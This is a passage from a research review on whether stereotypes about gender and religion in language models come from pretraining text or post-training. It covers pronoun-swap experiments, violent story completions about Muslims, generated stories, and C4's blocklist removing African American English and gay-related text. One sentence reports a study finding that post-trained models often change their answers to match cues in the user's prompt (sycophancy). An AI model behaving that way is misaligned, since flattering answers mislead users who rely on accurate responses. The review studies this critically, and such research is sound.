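| 1 billion | Male | 5,500–6,000 | 82 | 12.1% | 0.6% |
| 1 billion | Female | 5,500–6,000 | 91 | 7.1% | 0.7% |
| 7 billion | Male | 2,000–2,150 | 29 | 7.7% | 0.4% |
| 7 billion | Female | 2,000–2,150 | 18 | 4.5% | 0.4% |

Changing fewer than one token in a hundred shrank the gap in WinoBias accuracy between stereotyped and counter-stereotyped sentences in all four cases. The smaller model started with the larger gap, and its gap shrank more.

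The design rules out some uninteresting explanations. Nadkarni and colleagues found that repeating the same training on the same data gives slightly different results, because the processors divide up the work slightly differently each time. They therefore ran each version three times and compared the swapped runs with fresh runs on the original text. They had picked sentences on which the model was biased, so some of the bias would have disappeared by chance in any new run, but that should affect both sets of runs. A general drift toward "she" can't explain the results for female jobs, because the swap went in both directions.

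The main weakness is that Nadkarni and colleagues changed very little of the training. Five hundred steps of the smaller model cover about a billion of the 4 trillion tokens in pretraining. According to the checkpoint scores above, the model's stereotypes are still forming during this period, so the model may be unusually easy to influence. The researchers did not continue training to the end. If the remaining text had its usual pronouns, the frequency account implies that the stereotypes would mostly return. The Pythia experiment partly fills this gap by showing that pronouns still matter at the end of training.

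Neither experiment shows that pronouns near occupations are the only source of the bias. Nadkarni and colleagues say they don't expect any of their changes to isolate a single cause.

### Preferences that word counts don't explain

If models just match frequencies, a sentence with no gendered associations should produce no strong preference between "he" and "she". *Are Models Biased on Text without Gender-related Language?* tested this on 28 models. The researchers scored each word by its PMI with "she" minus its PMI with "he", using counts from the Pile. They chose 500 words with scores near zero, had ChatGPT write sentences using them, and discarded any sentence containing a strongly gendered word. Each sentence came in two versions that differed only in the pronoun, such as "We appreciate that he's here" and "We appreciate that she's here".

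A model counted as neutral on a pair if it gave neither version more than 1.65 times the probability of the other, which allows a split of up to about 62 to 38. Depending on the model and the test set, models were neutral on only about 9% to 41% of the pairs. Removing sentences with strongly gendered words from existing tests didn't help much either. On WinoBias, this raised the neutral share by at most about 6 points, and lowered it for some models.

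At first sight this is a serious problem for the frequency account. But an even split isn't really what the account predicts. By Bayes' rule:

P(she | words) / P(he | words) = [P(words | she) / P(words | he)] × [P(she) / P(he)]

Choosing words that go equally well with either pronoun brings the first ratio on the right close to 1. It doesn't affect the second, which depends on how common the pronouns are. In Meta's counts for Llama 2, forms of "he" appeared in about 1.8 times as many documents as forms of "she". If the total occurrences of the pronouns have a similar ratio, a model that matched the frequencies perfectly would favour "he" in these sentences, and the test would count it as biased.

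This may well explain why 22 of the 28 models favoured "he" in the sentence about appreciating someone's presence, but it can't explain the models that lean the other way. On the shortest sentences, the largest Pythia model favoured "she" over "he" by 21 percentage points, although it was trained on the Pile. OLMo-7B favoured "she" by 48 points, while Mistral's Mixtral favoured "he" by 52. Their training data seem unlikely to differ enough to account for these differences.

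The researchers looked for patterns in the sentences and found nothing obvious. They conclude that the preferences may not be a simple effect of the pretraining data. Words that are neutral on their own may be gendered in combination, which scores for individual words would miss. The sentences could also contain patterns typical of ChatGPT's writing that affect other models differently. Whatever the reason, a model's choice of pronoun depends on more than the gender associations of the individual words.

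Nadkarni and colleagues found a similar limit in another experiment, on how models learn facts. They picked facts that OLMo 2 had just learned, such as that Paris is the capital of France. In the latest stretch of training data, they replaced every document that mentioned both names in a fact, such as "Paris" and "France". After retraining, the model did worse on these facts, but its accuracy was still 31 to 67 points higher than if it had always guessed the most common answer. To wipe out the learning, they had to replace every document that mentioned either name, which in some runs meant 44% of the documents.

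Earlier training probably explains part of this, since it included other documents about Paris. Nadkarni and colleagues also suggest that models may connect two things through a chain of documents, none of which mentions both. Models could well learn stereotypes the same way. A developer who deleted every document containing both "Muslim" and "radical" might leave plenty of text that links Muslims to certain countries and those countries to extremism.

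### Is the same true of religion?

The interventions on Pythia and OLMo 2 both concern gender, and there seems to be no equivalent for religion in similar models. *GRADIEND* (2025) comes closest. It compares several ways of reducing bias in BERT, a masked model from 2018. One of them, counterfactual data augmentation, trains the model further on text in which words for one religion replace words for another.

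The results were mixed. BERT's religion score on StereoSet went from 52.8% to 55.2%, slightly further from the ideal of 50%, but the margin of error was about 3.6 points either way. On a test of associations between sentence embeddings, where zero is ideal, the score improved from 0.38 to 0.16. These results don't support strong conclusions about chatbots, or even about BERT.

Religion is also harder to experiment on than gender. "He" and "she" are nearly interchangeable, so a program can swap them and usually get a sensible sentence. Swapping "Muslims" for "Christians" in "Muslims fast during Ramadan" makes the sentence false, and a model retrained on thousands of such sentences would learn false facts in addition to any change in its stereotypes.

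Even so, it would be surprising if religious stereotypes got into models in some completely different way, because the loss is calculated the same way for every token, whether it is "she" or "radical". We don't know how strongly word frequencies shape a model's religious stereotypes, or how much the stereotypes would weaken if someone changed the text.

Replacing whole documents, as Nadkarni and colleagues did for facts, would avoid the problem of false sentences. A researcher could replace documents that link "Muslim" with "radical" with unrelated ones, then retrain the model. Measuring the result might be harder, since both benchmarks have so few religion items.

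## Do finished models still show religious and gender stereotypes?

Finished models still produce stereotypes, but rarely when someone asks about them directly. In 2021, a leading model continued most stories about Muslims with violence. Current assistants get nearly perfect scores on some multiple-choice tests of bias, yet 12 of the 23 models in one large study gave Jewish characters jobs in finance unusually often. It is much less clear how much of this stereotyping comes from web text and how much comes from post-training, the later stage that turns a pretrained model into an assistant.

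### Muslims and violence, 2021 to 2023

In *Persistent Anti-Muslim Bias in Large Language Models*, Abid, Farooqi and Zou (2021) gave OpenAI's GPT-3 the words "Two Muslims walked into a" and had it continue the text 100 times. Of the 100 continuations, 66 contained a violent term such as "bomb", "kill" or "shooting". When "Christians" replaced "Muslims", 13% to 15% did. In *When AI Takes Sides on Questions of Faith*, Israelsen, Carty and colleagues (2026) give a range of 5% to 15% for all the other religious groups in that test, including Christians. GPT-3 also completed an analogy by linking "Muslim" to "terrorist" 23% of the time, and "Jewish" to "money" 5% of the time.

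The word list was crude. It included "shot" and matched parts of words, so a story in which two Muslims order "two shots of vodka" would count as violent. But the same list was used for every religion, so it can hardly explain a gap of 50 points. This version of GPT-3 had no post-training to avoid offensive output, so the result is good evidence of what a model can learn from text alone.

Abid and colleagues then put a compliment before the prompt, such as "Muslims are hard-working." Averaged over 50 positive adjectives, the share of violent completions fell to 46%. It fell to 20% in another 120 prompts that used the six most effective adjectives, a rate that samples of this size can't distinguish from the rate for Christians. "Calm" made no significant difference, while "luxurious" worked well because it turned the stories towards money. So the compliments mostly changed the subject, and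 there is no reason to think they weakened the underlying association.

OpenAI next used human ratings to train a less offensive version, InstructGPT. Hemmatian and Varshney (2022), in *Debiased Large Language Models Still Associate Muslims with Uniquely Violent Acts*, registered their design in advance and repeated the test on it. They counted only stories in which the person in the prompt commits a violent crime. They also tried prompts that gave a name but no religion, using either made-up names common among followers of each religion or the names of celebrities. The table shows how many stories they counted, out of roughly 200 per religion for religious labels and 160 for each kind of name.

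| Prompt | Muslim | Christian | Hindu |
|---|---|---|---|
| Religious label | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Common name | 18 | 8 | 4 |
| Celebrity's name | 9 | 1 | 4 |

With labels, the rate for Muslims was about 3%. The stricter definition explains only part of the fall from GPT-3's 66%. In 27% of the violent stories, the named person was not the perpetrator, and in 16% it was unclear whether the act was a crime. If the same percentages applied to GPT-3's violent stories, its rate under the stricter definition would still be around 40%.

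All five of the remaining violent stories were about Muslims. If religion made no difference, this would happen by chance only about once in 240 tries. Hemmatian and Varshney suspect a floor effect, meaning that InstructGPT wrote so little violence that a bias would be hard to detect.

Replacing the word "Muslim" with common Muslim names raised the rate of violent completions to about 11%, and Hemmatian and Varshney conclude that post-training had addressed the bias triggered by the label but not the underlying association between Muslims and violence. That is plausible, but names also raised the rate for Christians and Hindus. Some of the increase probably comes from the type of text the model was imitating, since "A Muslim walked into a" sounds like the start of a joke, while a full name followed by "walked into a" sounds like a crime report. Even so, Muslim names led to more than twice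 as many violent crimes as Christian names, and bombs and terrorism appeared only in stories about Muslims. A general bias against foreign names can't explain this, because Hindu names led to the fewest crimes.

Hemmatian, Baltaji and Varshney (2023), in *Muslim-Violence Bias Persists in Debiased GPT Models*, added ChatGPT to the comparison. When prompts used religious labels, ChatGPT's bias was many times stronger than InstructGPT's, though still weaker than GPT-3's. When prompts used common names instead, ChatGPT and InstructGPT were about equally biased. Progress on a stereotype can evidently reverse from one product to the next, but the test doesn't show why, since OpenAI may have changed the pretraining data, the post-training or both.

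### Religion in current assistants

Researchers have tested newer models on religion in several ways, though none of the tests described here repeats the "walked into a" prompt. Israelsen and colleagues tested 20 models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Grok 4.3, by posing as a lifelong follower of one religion who feels drawn to another. Their 14 categories, which included atheist and agnostic, gave 182 possible conversions. Another model rated each answer from 1 (strongly discouraging) to 7 (strongly encouraging), and its ratings agreed closely with those of six people on a sample of 28 answers.

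A model that treated religions alike would encourage people to join each one about as much as to leave it, but none of the 20 models did. On average, they favoured Catholics, Bahá'ís and Sikhs, and disfavoured Jehovah's Witnesses, atheists and agnostics. The odds of encouraging someone to join were 67% lower for Jehovah's Witnesses than for Catholics.

Averaged across models, Muslims, Jews, Hindus and Buddhists came out close to even, but some individual models had strong preferences. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6 clearly favoured Buddhism, while Grok 4.20 and GPT-5.4 clearly disfavoured it.

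Israelsen and colleagues don't call these differences bias, since religions differ in how easy they are to join and how much they demand. For example, when a Jewish user considered joining the Jehovah's Witnesses, Claude Sonnet 4.6 warned of failed prophecies and the hardships that former members report. A test of advice also can't detect a stereotype like the one in GPT-3, because a model could give even-handed advice about converting to Islam and still write every thriller's bomber as a Muslim.

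Stories are better for detecting that kind of association. Le Jeune, Duchesne and colleagues (2026), in *StereoTales*, collected about 650,000 of them from 23 models in ten languages. Each prompt fixed one fact about the main character, such as religion or income, and a situation, such as a job interview. Three models then extracted whatever other facts the story supplied. The researchers kept associations that were statistically significant and had a lift of at least 2:

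lift = P(trait given group) / P(trait)

All 23 models tested produced stories with associations that reinforce harmful stereotypes, between 20 and 45 per model, as judged by a British panel of 247 people. Twelve models linked Jewish characters with finance, and ten made rich characters Jewish unusually often. Such links are measured by lift, and a lift of 2 for Jewish characters and finance would mean that they work in finance twice as often as characters in general. Claude Opus 4.6, one of the models tested, scores 99.7% on BBQ, the multiple-choice test of bias, so choosing unbiased answers from a list evidently doesn't guarantee unbiased stories.

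Much of this stereotyping can't be seen in a single story. A Jewish banker is an unremarkable character, and the stereotype becomes visible only when hundreds of stories have one. The stereotypes also vary with the language of the prompt. About half of the harmful associations appeared in at most two of the ten languages.

In *When Personalization Becomes Bias*, Khan, Umer and colleagues (2026) had the free versions of ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok write 432 emails from financial advisers to clients about shares, houses and life insurance. Only 12% to 18% of the emails were free of religious language or undertones. But the prompts usually named a religion, as in an email from a Muslim adviser to a Hindu client, and such a prompt could reasonably mean that the email should reflect the religion.

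Nine of each model's 144 emails came from prompts that didn't mention religion, and all nine were neutral. Among the other 135, only 7% to 13% were neutral, so the models nearly always used a religious cue when they had one. The most worrying emails came from prompts that gave the adviser a religion and the client none. In 21 of 27 such combinations, the emails appealed to the adviser's faith as if the client shared it. Khan and colleagues examined the wording of the emails but not whether the financial advice differed. They collected the emails in May and June 2025, and newer models have since replaced the ones they tested.

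Assistants tend to leave religion out of their answers when the user doesn't mention it. Wingate, Carty and colleagues (2026), in *Omissive Bias in Religious Representation*, asked 27 models 150 everyday questions about topics such as forgiveness, marriage and addiction. Only about 8% of the answers mentioned a religion, a religious leader or a practice such as prayer. In a survey of 1,125 Americans, the typical respondent thought an answer to such questions would "maybe" refer to religion.

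The size of that gap means little, because Wingate and colleagues started with 343 questions and kept the 150 on which people and models differed most. One question they use to illustrate the gap is how old the universe is, and "13.8 billion years" seems a complete answer to that. They also say both that models bring up religion relatively often when discussing grief and that they rarely do. The low rate of mentions is still informative, but it resembles under-representation more than stereotyping. It also doesn't show whether minority religions fare worse, because a mention of any religion counted.

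### Women and men in generated stories

Gadhia and colleagues provide unusually clear evidence on gender because they tested the same model, the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3, after pretraining and after each of three stages of post-training. Those stages trained it on example answers, on which of two answers is better, and on tasks with checkable solutions. At each point, the model wrote stories about workers in 15 occupations. The prompt gave the worker's job and education but not their gender, and a classifier then identified the worker's gender in each story.

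After the first, second and third stages, the odds that the character was a woman were 2.31, 2.77 and 3.14 times those of the pretrained model. If the odds for every job rose by a factor of 3.14, a job with 10% women would go to 26% and one with 50% would go to 76%, but the jobs would keep the same order when ranked by their share of women. The actual results broadly followed this pattern. In the final model, most occupations had a larger share of women than in US labour statistics, except those that men dominate most heavily, and the pretrained model's stereotypes about which jobs suit women persisted.

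Some of the first increase may come from a change in prompts. A pretrained model can't follow instructions reliably, so Gadhia and colleagues gave it the opening of a story to continue, but gave the later versions a request. The prompts stayed the same from then on, so this change can't explain the rise from 2.31 to 3.14.

When the prompt stated the gender, post-training made stories about men more varied in content, by 0.69 to 0.99 standard deviations depending on the stage. Stories about women became only slightly more varied after the first stage, and those from later versions were not significantly more varied than the pretrained model's. So the finished model writes about women more often, but its stories about them are more alike than its stories about men.

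Thaler and colleagues found a similar pattern in the older OLMo 7B. Women held an even smaller share of jobs in the pretrained model's output than in its training corpus, Dolma. Post-training raised that share, but the jobs were still divided along gender stereotypes.

Only three of the 23 models tested by Le Jeune and colleagues linked women with administrative jobs across languages, while 12 linked Jewish characters with finance. These counts aren't a fair test of whether developers have been more successful with gender than with religion, because the lift of a trait can't exceed one divided by the group's share of the characters. If a third of the characters are women, their lift is at most 3, and women must hold two-thirds of the administrative jobs for the association to count. A religion with a tenth of the characters could reach a lift of 10.

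Names can carry several stereotypes at once. In *Laissez-Faire Harms*, Shieh, Vassel and colleagues (2025) asked somewhat older models for stories without specifying anyone's identity. Claude cast a character called Juan as a struggling student 1,380 times and as a star student once. Such patterns disadvantaged characters from many groups, including female and non-binary characters.

### The case for post-training as the source

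The main argument for blaming post-training is that models pretrained on similar web text behave differently. In the conversion test, which model was used and its interaction with the religions accounted for 36% of the variation in ratings. Israelsen and colleagues think this is too much to come from pretraining data alone.

Their own breakdown makes the argument look weaker. Of the 36%, 14.8 points reflect how much a model encourages conversion, whichever religions are involved. Anthropic's models tend to discourage it, and the others tend to encourage it. Only 21.1 points reflect differences in which religions the models favour, while the preferences they share account for 30.2%. Those shared preferences could come from common web text, but also from similar post-training or from real differences between the religions. Companies also don't all pretrain on the same text, so even the 21.1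 points might not come from post-training.

Post-training can introduce some biases. *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (2026) reports how often models change an answer because of a cue in the prompt, such as the user suggesting a different answer. Four of five pretrained models did so only about 0.2% to 4% as often as their post-trained versions. Part of the difference may be that post-trained models are more responsive to the prompt in general. Social stereotypes, by contrast, are already plainly present in web text and in pretrained models.

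Some evidence also suggests that developers have concentrated on gender. When Le Jeune and colleagues asked the models to rate how harmful each association was, the models rated gender stereotypes as more harmful than the British panel did, and religious ones as less harmful. Web text alone seems unlikely to produce that pattern in models from American, European and Chinese companies. However, the panel was 90% white, and people elsewhere might rate the same stereotypes differently.

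### The case for pretraining

If post-training mainly teaches a model to be careful around words like "Muslim", less direct cues should still bring out the old association. The results with Muslim names fit this well, but names don't always reveal more than explicit labels. In *Measuring Stereotype and Deviation Biases in Large Language Models*, Wang, Brignac and colleagues (2025) had four models from 2024 invent profiles of people whose race or gender was either stated outright or implied by a name. This choice made little difference to the political views the models gave them.

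The religion GPT-4o mini gave people differed greatly depending on whether the prompt stated their race or only implied it through a name. The model described 46% of people with names typical of Black Americans as Muslim, and 80% of those with names typical of white Americans as Jewish. Both results differed significantly from those for people whose race was stated. Results from names can depend heavily on which names are used, and the 80% probably reflects the researchers' selection more than any stereotype about white people.

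Evidence from inside the models also points to pretraining as the source of the bias. Yahia and colleagues compared the pretrained and post-trained versions of three small models, from the OLMo 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.2 families. Post-training changed the strength of stereotyped preferences only modestly. For stereotypes about professions, the preference rose by 14% in OLMo 2 and 10% in Qwen2.5, and fell by 9% in Llama 3.2. In all three models, the same parts of the network produced the preference before and after post-training. Yahia and colleagues conclude that developers need to deal with bias during pretraining.

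That conclusion goes further than their evidence. They measured the probabilities that models assign to ready-made sentences, and an assistant may rate a stereotyped sentence as likely without ever writing one for a user. Post-training made more difference in an earlier comparison based on what models write. In *Generative language models exhibit social identity biases*, Hu, Kyrychenko and colleagues (2024) had 77 models complete sentences starting with "We are" and "They are". Nearly all the pretrained models wrote more positive sentences about "we" and more hostile ones about "they", and many were about as biased as web text. Models with post-training were generally less biased, though the study tested attitudes to outsiders in general, not to any religion or gender.

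Le Jeune and colleagues collected stories from 23 models made by ten companies, and a quarter of the harmful associations in the stories appeared in at least half of the models. This overlap is another sign that the stereotypes have a common source. Web text is an obvious candidate, but Le Jeune and colleagues note that the companies may also use similar post-training methods.

### What would separate the two explanations

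The two explanations are compatible, because a stereotype and the differences between models can have different sources. Suppose every company's pretrained model writes violent stories about Muslims 60% of the time, and post-training reduces this to 2% at one company and 12% at another. The finished models then differ only because of post-training, although the association comes from the web.

*Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) describes an experiment on cognitive biases, which are systematic errors of judgement. It combined each of several pretrained models with each of several sets of post-training data. Models with the same pretraining showed more similar biases than models with the same post-training data. There seems to be no comparable experiment on religious or gender stereotypes, though one would be useful.

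Even that design would miss a stereotype that all the pretrained models share, since swapping one model for another would leave it in place. To detect it, researchers would have to change the pretraining text, as in the pronoun experiments on Pythia and OLMo 2, and then give the models trained on the edited and original text identical post-training. If the model trained on edited text wrote fewer violent stories about people with Muslim names, some of the bias in the finished assistant must have come from the pretraining text. If it didn't, either the bias came from post-training or the edit missed the text that caused it.

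Post-trained models also increasingly shape the data used to pretrain new ones. Qwen2.5's developers, for example, used earlier assistants to filter its pretraining data and write some of it. This might help explain why Gadhia and colleagues found that pretrained Olmo 3 already overrepresented women relative to US labour statistics in nearly all of 84 occupations, although web text usually leans towards men. If Olmo 3's pretraining data contained enough text written by assistants, the model would have shown some effects of post-training before its own post-training began.

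## What does the C4 cleaning pipeline remove, and whose text is it?

C4's blocklist removed about 8% of the documents that had passed the pipeline's other rules, but 42% of those that looked like African American English. It also removed a lot of inoffensive writing about gay people, though apparently much less about religious minorities. Even without the blocklist, only about 0.11% of the documents would have been in African American English, so the list worsened a shortage that mostly had other causes.

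### The rules

Google researchers made C4 to train a language model called T5. As Raffel, Shazeer and colleagues (2019) explain in *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer*, most of the text in Common Crawl isn't natural language, but menus, error messages, duplicates and gibberish. They also wanted to get rid of material that seemed unlikely to help with their tasks, such as source code and offensive language. These are their rules, with the blocklist moved to the end:

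1. Keep a page only if a language detector gives at least a 99% probability that it is in English.
2. Keep a line only if it ends in a full stop, exclamation mark, question mark or closing quotation mark.
3. Drop lines of fewer than three words and pages of fewer than five sentences.
4. Drop any line containing the word "Javascript", and any page containing a curly bracket (usually a sign of computer code) or "lorem ipsum", the dummy Latin that designers use as placeholder text.
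5. If the same three sentences appear in a row more than once in the corpus, keep only one copy.
6. Drop any page that contains any word on a blocklist.

*The FineWeb Datasets* reports how much text some of these rules removed from the same scrape after basic cleaning. The punctuation rule removed about 30% of the tokens and the curly bracket rule 2.8%, while the rules on "Javascript" and "lorem ipsum" removed less than 0.5% each. The punctuation rule is good at catching menus and headlines, but it also catches poems, song lyrics and chat, where people often leave out the full stop.

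Dodge and colleagues produced versions of C4 with and without the blocklist. The last row and column of this table are derived from their counts.

| Version | Documents | Tokens | Tokens per document |
|---|---|---|---|
| English pages, no other rules | 1.1 billion | 1.4 trillion | 1,300 |
| All rules except the blocklist | 395 million | 198 billion | 501 |
| Finished C4 | 365 million | 156 billion | 427 |
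| Removed by the blocklist | 30 million | 42 billion | 1,400 |

The blocklist accounts for about 4% of the English documents that C4's rules removed. Dodge and colleagues checked whose text was in that 4%, but not in the roughly 700 million other removed documents. Their audit therefore can't show whether the punctuation rule, for example, removes some groups' writing more often than others'.

### A list made for autocomplete

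The blocklist comes from the stock photo company Shutterstock, which used it to keep rude words out of its search suggestions and recommendations. Shutterstock's *Our List of Dirty, Naughty, Obscene, and Otherwise Bad Words* (2012) covers 27 languages. Its compilers chose words by asking "What wouldn't we want to suggest that people look at?" They call the choices subjective, note that the answer varies between cultures, and invite anyone to add words.

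Blocking a list of words makes sense for autocomplete, where mistakes do little harm. If a search box doesn't suggest "sex education", users can still type it themselves. But C4 removed every page that used a word on the list, and because the list includes "sex", that removed pages about sex education. The list also contains "porn" and several slurs, including one that Black speakers have reclaimed.

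The list also affected T5's vocabulary. The developers built the English part of the vocabulary from the cleaned text, which contained no listed words, so T5 has no token for "sex" and splits the word into "s" and "ex".

### Long documents

The blocklist removed 7.6% of documents but 21% of tokens, because the documents it removed were on average more than three times as long as those that stayed. A longer document has more chances to contain a listed word. If every word has the same small probability p of being on the list, independently of the others, then for a page of n words:

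P(removed) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

One swear word is enough to delete an entire novel, or a whole comment thread in which only one person swore. Longer documents are therefore more likely to be removed. If one word in 10,000 were on the list and those words were spread at random, a 300-word page would have a 3% chance of removal, a 5,000-word article 39%, and a 20,000-word report 86%. Length matters less than this in real text, because listed words cluster in certain documents.

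For the groups discussed below, Dodge and colleagues report only the share of documents removed. If a group's removed documents were longer on average than those kept, it lost a larger share of its text than those figures suggest.

### Most removed documents were not mainly sexual

Dodge and colleagues used a program to sort a random sample of 100,000 removed documents into 50 clusters by similarity of vocabulary. Only 16 of the clusters, holding 31% of the documents, were largely sexual. Others were about medicine, science, law, politics, gaming, infant care and religion.

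The other 69% included some clusters of hate speech, and a cluster that is mostly about gaming can still include abusive posts. Even so, if the sample is representative, about 21 million of the 30 million removed documents were in clusters that weren't largely sexual. Many of those were presumably ordinary pages that used a listed word in passing or in a medical or legal sense.

### Sexual orientation, gender and religion

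To find out which groups the removed documents were about, Dodge and colleagues calculated the pointwise mutual information (PMI) between removal by the blocklist and each of 22 sets of identity terms. Removal was most strongly associated with "lesbian" and "gay", followed by "heterosexual", "homosexual" and "bisexual".

"Heterosexual" is so high on the list probably because people mostly use it when discussing sexuality, where words like "sex" tend to appear too. "Straight" has one of the weakest associations, since it usually describes lines, roads or hair. Even if the blocklist penalises a topic, whichever group the page is about, in practice it affects gay people most. A straight couple's wedding blog rarely mentions their orientation, while a gay couple's blog may well include the phrase "same-sex marriage". Because of the hyphen, the filter probably treats "sex" as a separate word,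 which would be enough to delete the page.

Dodge and colleagues also examined 50 removed documents that mentioned "lesbian" and 50 that mentioned "gay". Neither offensive nor sexual content appeared in 22% of the "lesbian" documents and 36% of the "gay" documents. Several of these were about same-sex relationships, including marriage and dating. Because the samples are small, the true figures could be anywhere from about 13% to 35% for "lesbian" and 24% to 50% for "gay", so the difference between the two terms may be due to chance.

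These percentages also mean that most of the sampled documents were offensive or sexual, which is the best argument for the blocklist. A lot of the web text that contains "lesbian" is pornography, and a model trained on less of it might associate lesbians less with sex. But the remaining text portrays gay people better only if the list removed hostile text about them at a higher rate than other text about them. Dodge and colleagues sampled only removed documents, so neither rate is known. They note that people can express hatred without using any bad words, and a blocklist misses such text. A sermon calling gay people a danger to children could easily stay in C4, even though the list would remove a legislature's debate on same-sex marriage.

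The evidence on religion comes from an appendix chart in which Dodge and colleagues rank all 22 sets of terms by PMI. Counting from the weakest association with removal, "Christian" is 4th, "Jewish" 7th and "Muslim" 8th. Mentions of the two minority religions were somewhat more closely associated with removal than mentions of Christianity, but less so than mentions of "man", which is 9th. "Christian" is also a first name, which may weaken its association. The chart has no terms for Hindus, Buddhists, Sikhs or atheists.

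The results for gender are inconsistent. "Woman" was more strongly associated with removal than "man", but "male" was more strongly associated with it than "female". Stranisci and Hardmeier tested the same list on newer web pages and found that it removed mentions of women at a higher rate than mentions of men.

The chart's scale starts at zero, so even the terms at the bottom apparently had some association with removal. Document length could explain this, because a long document is more likely both to mention any given group and to contain a listed word. The order of the terms is therefore more informative than the size of any single score, unless some groups are mentioned mostly in long documents.

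### Minority dialects

"African American" is in sixth place on the same chart, so the list did not remove an unusual amount of text that uses the term. It removed a much larger share of text written in African American English. Dodge and colleagues used the dialect model built from tweets and census data to label each document with its most probable category. The categories are African American English, Hispanic-aligned English, White-aligned English and a fourth that the model's makers had intended for Asian-aligned English.

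| Dialect label | Removal rate | Share of finished C4 | Estimated share before the blocklist |
|---|---|---|---|
| African American English | 42% | 0.07% | 0.11% |
| Hispanic-aligned English | 32% | 0.09% | 0.12% |
| White-aligned English | 6.2% | 97.8% | 97.7% |
| Other | 7.2% | 2.0% | 2.1% |

The last column is a back-calculation from the other two. For every 100 documents in the finished corpus, 0.07 are in African American English. Since 58% of such documents survived, there must have been 0.07 / 0.58 = 0.12 of them before. The same calculation for all four labels gives a total of 106.7 documents before the blocklist for every 100 after it. So:

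share before = 0.12 / 106.7 = 0.11%

Because the 0.07% figure is rounded, the answer could be between about 0.105% and 0.12%. The removal rates also imply that the blocklist removed 6.3% of all documents, while the document counts give 7.6%. It is unclear why these differ, but using 7.6% still gives an answer of 0.11%.

The blocklist therefore reduced the dialect's share of the corpus by more than a third, from about one document in 900 to one in 1,400. But dropping the list would have restored only about 185,000 documents to a corpus of 365 million. About one in eight Americans is Black, and roughly half of C4's pages are on American servers, so the dialect's 0.11% share before the blocklist was very low even if most Black Americans rarely write in it online.

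Some of the shortage probably comes from the crawler's choice of sites. C4's other rules, especially the punctuation rule, may also have contributed. Dodge and colleagues could have tested the rules' effect by running the dialect model on the version of the corpus without them, but they report no such result.

### How reliable are the dialect figures?

The dialect model was trained on tweets, which are shorter and less formal than most web documents. It also gives each document a single label, so a long article that quotes several people speaking African American English would probably be labeled White-aligned. The model may therefore miss a lot of the dialect, in which case African American English makes up more than 0.11% of the corpus.

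A more serious problem is that the dialect model may label documents as African American English partly because they contain words on the blocklist. If a reclaimed slur is common in the tweets from which the model learned the dialect, a document containing that slur is more likely to get the label, and the blocklist is certain to remove that document. The 42% removal rate would then overstate how much of the dialect's ordinary writing the list removed. Relabeling the documents with the listed words hidden from the model would show how large this effect is.

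This probably doesn't account for the entire gap between 42% and 6.2%. If a word on the list is common in a dialect, the list does remove more of that dialect. But 42% is an uncertain estimate for documents with a particular label, and shouldn't be read as the removal rate for Black writers.

Dodge and colleagues say, plausibly, that models trained on the filtered text will perform poorly on text from and about minorities, but they didn't train any models to check. Raffel and colleagues did compare models trained on C4 with models trained on a version that kept only the English filter, but they measured only general abilities such as translation and question answering. The fully filtered corpus gave better results on every task. Because they removed the other rules all at once, this shows that some of those rules were useful, but not whether the blocklist was one of them.

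### Who kept the list

*The FineWeb Datasets* provides some evidence that models don't need the word list to do well on benchmarks. Its researchers applied C4's other rules to the same scrape and matched C4's score on HellaSwag, a test of common sense. They don't name the word list among the rules they used, though they had already blocked pornography with a list of adult websites. This is only one benchmark, but if the word list greatly improved a model's abilities, they would probably have had trouble matching C4 without it.

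Dodge and colleagues recommended against using blocklists, and some developers agreed. DeepMind chose Google's SafeSearch filter over word lists for its Gopher models, citing the evidence from C4 in *Scaling Language Models* (2021). But 10% of Gopher's training text came from C4, so about 30 billion of its 300 billion training tokens had been through the blocklist. Meta also used C4 to train its first Llama model. Text that the list removed in 2019 was therefore missing from part of the training data of later models, even when their developers had rejected the list.

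Other developers kept C4's blocklist rule. *A Survey on Data Selection for Language Models* (2024) reports that mC4, the multilingual version of C4, drops any page containing a listed word. *The Lucie-7B LLM and the Lucie Training Dataset* (2025) reports that the multilingual model's developers applied C4's filters, including the removal of documents with toxic words, to some of their web data.

Several projects have found other ways to deal with adult or offensive pages:

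- Abadji, Ortiz Suarez and colleagues (2022), in *Towards a Cleaner Document-Oriented Multilingual Crawled Corpus*, compared pages' addresses with a list of about 3.7 million adult sites and pages. They labelled the matches instead of deleting them, so users of the corpus can decide what to do with them.
- The developers of the models in *Salamandra Technical Report* (2025) filtered harmful pages from a later version of that corpus, using a score based on how predictable a language model finds the text.
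- In its early stages, the pipeline in *FLUX* checks for bad words in a page's web address. Some words are enough to reject a page on their own, while milder ones count only if there are at least two.
- *Getting Your Indices in a Row* (2025) uses Shutterstock's list to search training data for offensive terms, without removing anything.

It's hard to say how common the list is among the best-known models. Stranisci and Hardmeier's survey places only C4, Falcon and Gemma under rule-based filters for harmful content. The reports for ten other models, including GPT-4, Claude and DeepSeek-V3, mention no filtering strategy of this kind, so their developers could have used the same list, a different one or none.

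The list was still in use in 2026, with a more lenient rule. *From Data to Device* (Gold, Schwirjow and colleagues, 2026) used the German and English versions to clean web text for a small German model. It removed a text only if more than 0.5% of its words were on the list, to spare documents with isolated matches. Under this rule, short texts are most at risk, because one listed word is enough to remove a 150-word comment, while a 1,000-word article can contain five and stay in the corpus.

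## Do toxicity filters treat groups more fairly than word lists?

Toxicity classifiers, which score a whole sentence instead of looking for a banned word, are fairer in one respect. The ones researchers have compared with C4's blocklist remove much less text about every group. But most of them still remove sentences about women more often than sentences about men, and the gap is sometimes proportionally wider than the blocklist's. Toxicity classifiers have also mistaken harmless writing about gay people, or in African American English, for abuse. We know little about how they treat religious minorities, because neither of the main comparisons measured it.

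### How a classifier learns what is toxic

To build a toxicity classifier, a developer collects thousands of online comments, has people label each one as toxic or not, and trains a program to predict the labels. The program can then score any new text from 0 to 1.

Jigsaw, a unit of Google's parent company Alphabet, found that early versions of its toxicity classifier gave high scores to harmless sentences such as "I am a gay man". In *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification*, Dixon, Li and colleagues (2017) describe training the classifier on 127,820 comments from Wikipedia's talk pages, where editors discuss articles. Raters marked a comment as toxic if it was rude, disrespectful or unreasonable enough to drive someone out of the discussion.

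The reason was that "gay" appeared in 3% of the toxic comments but only 0.5% of all comments. About 9.6% of comments were toxic, so by Bayes' rule:

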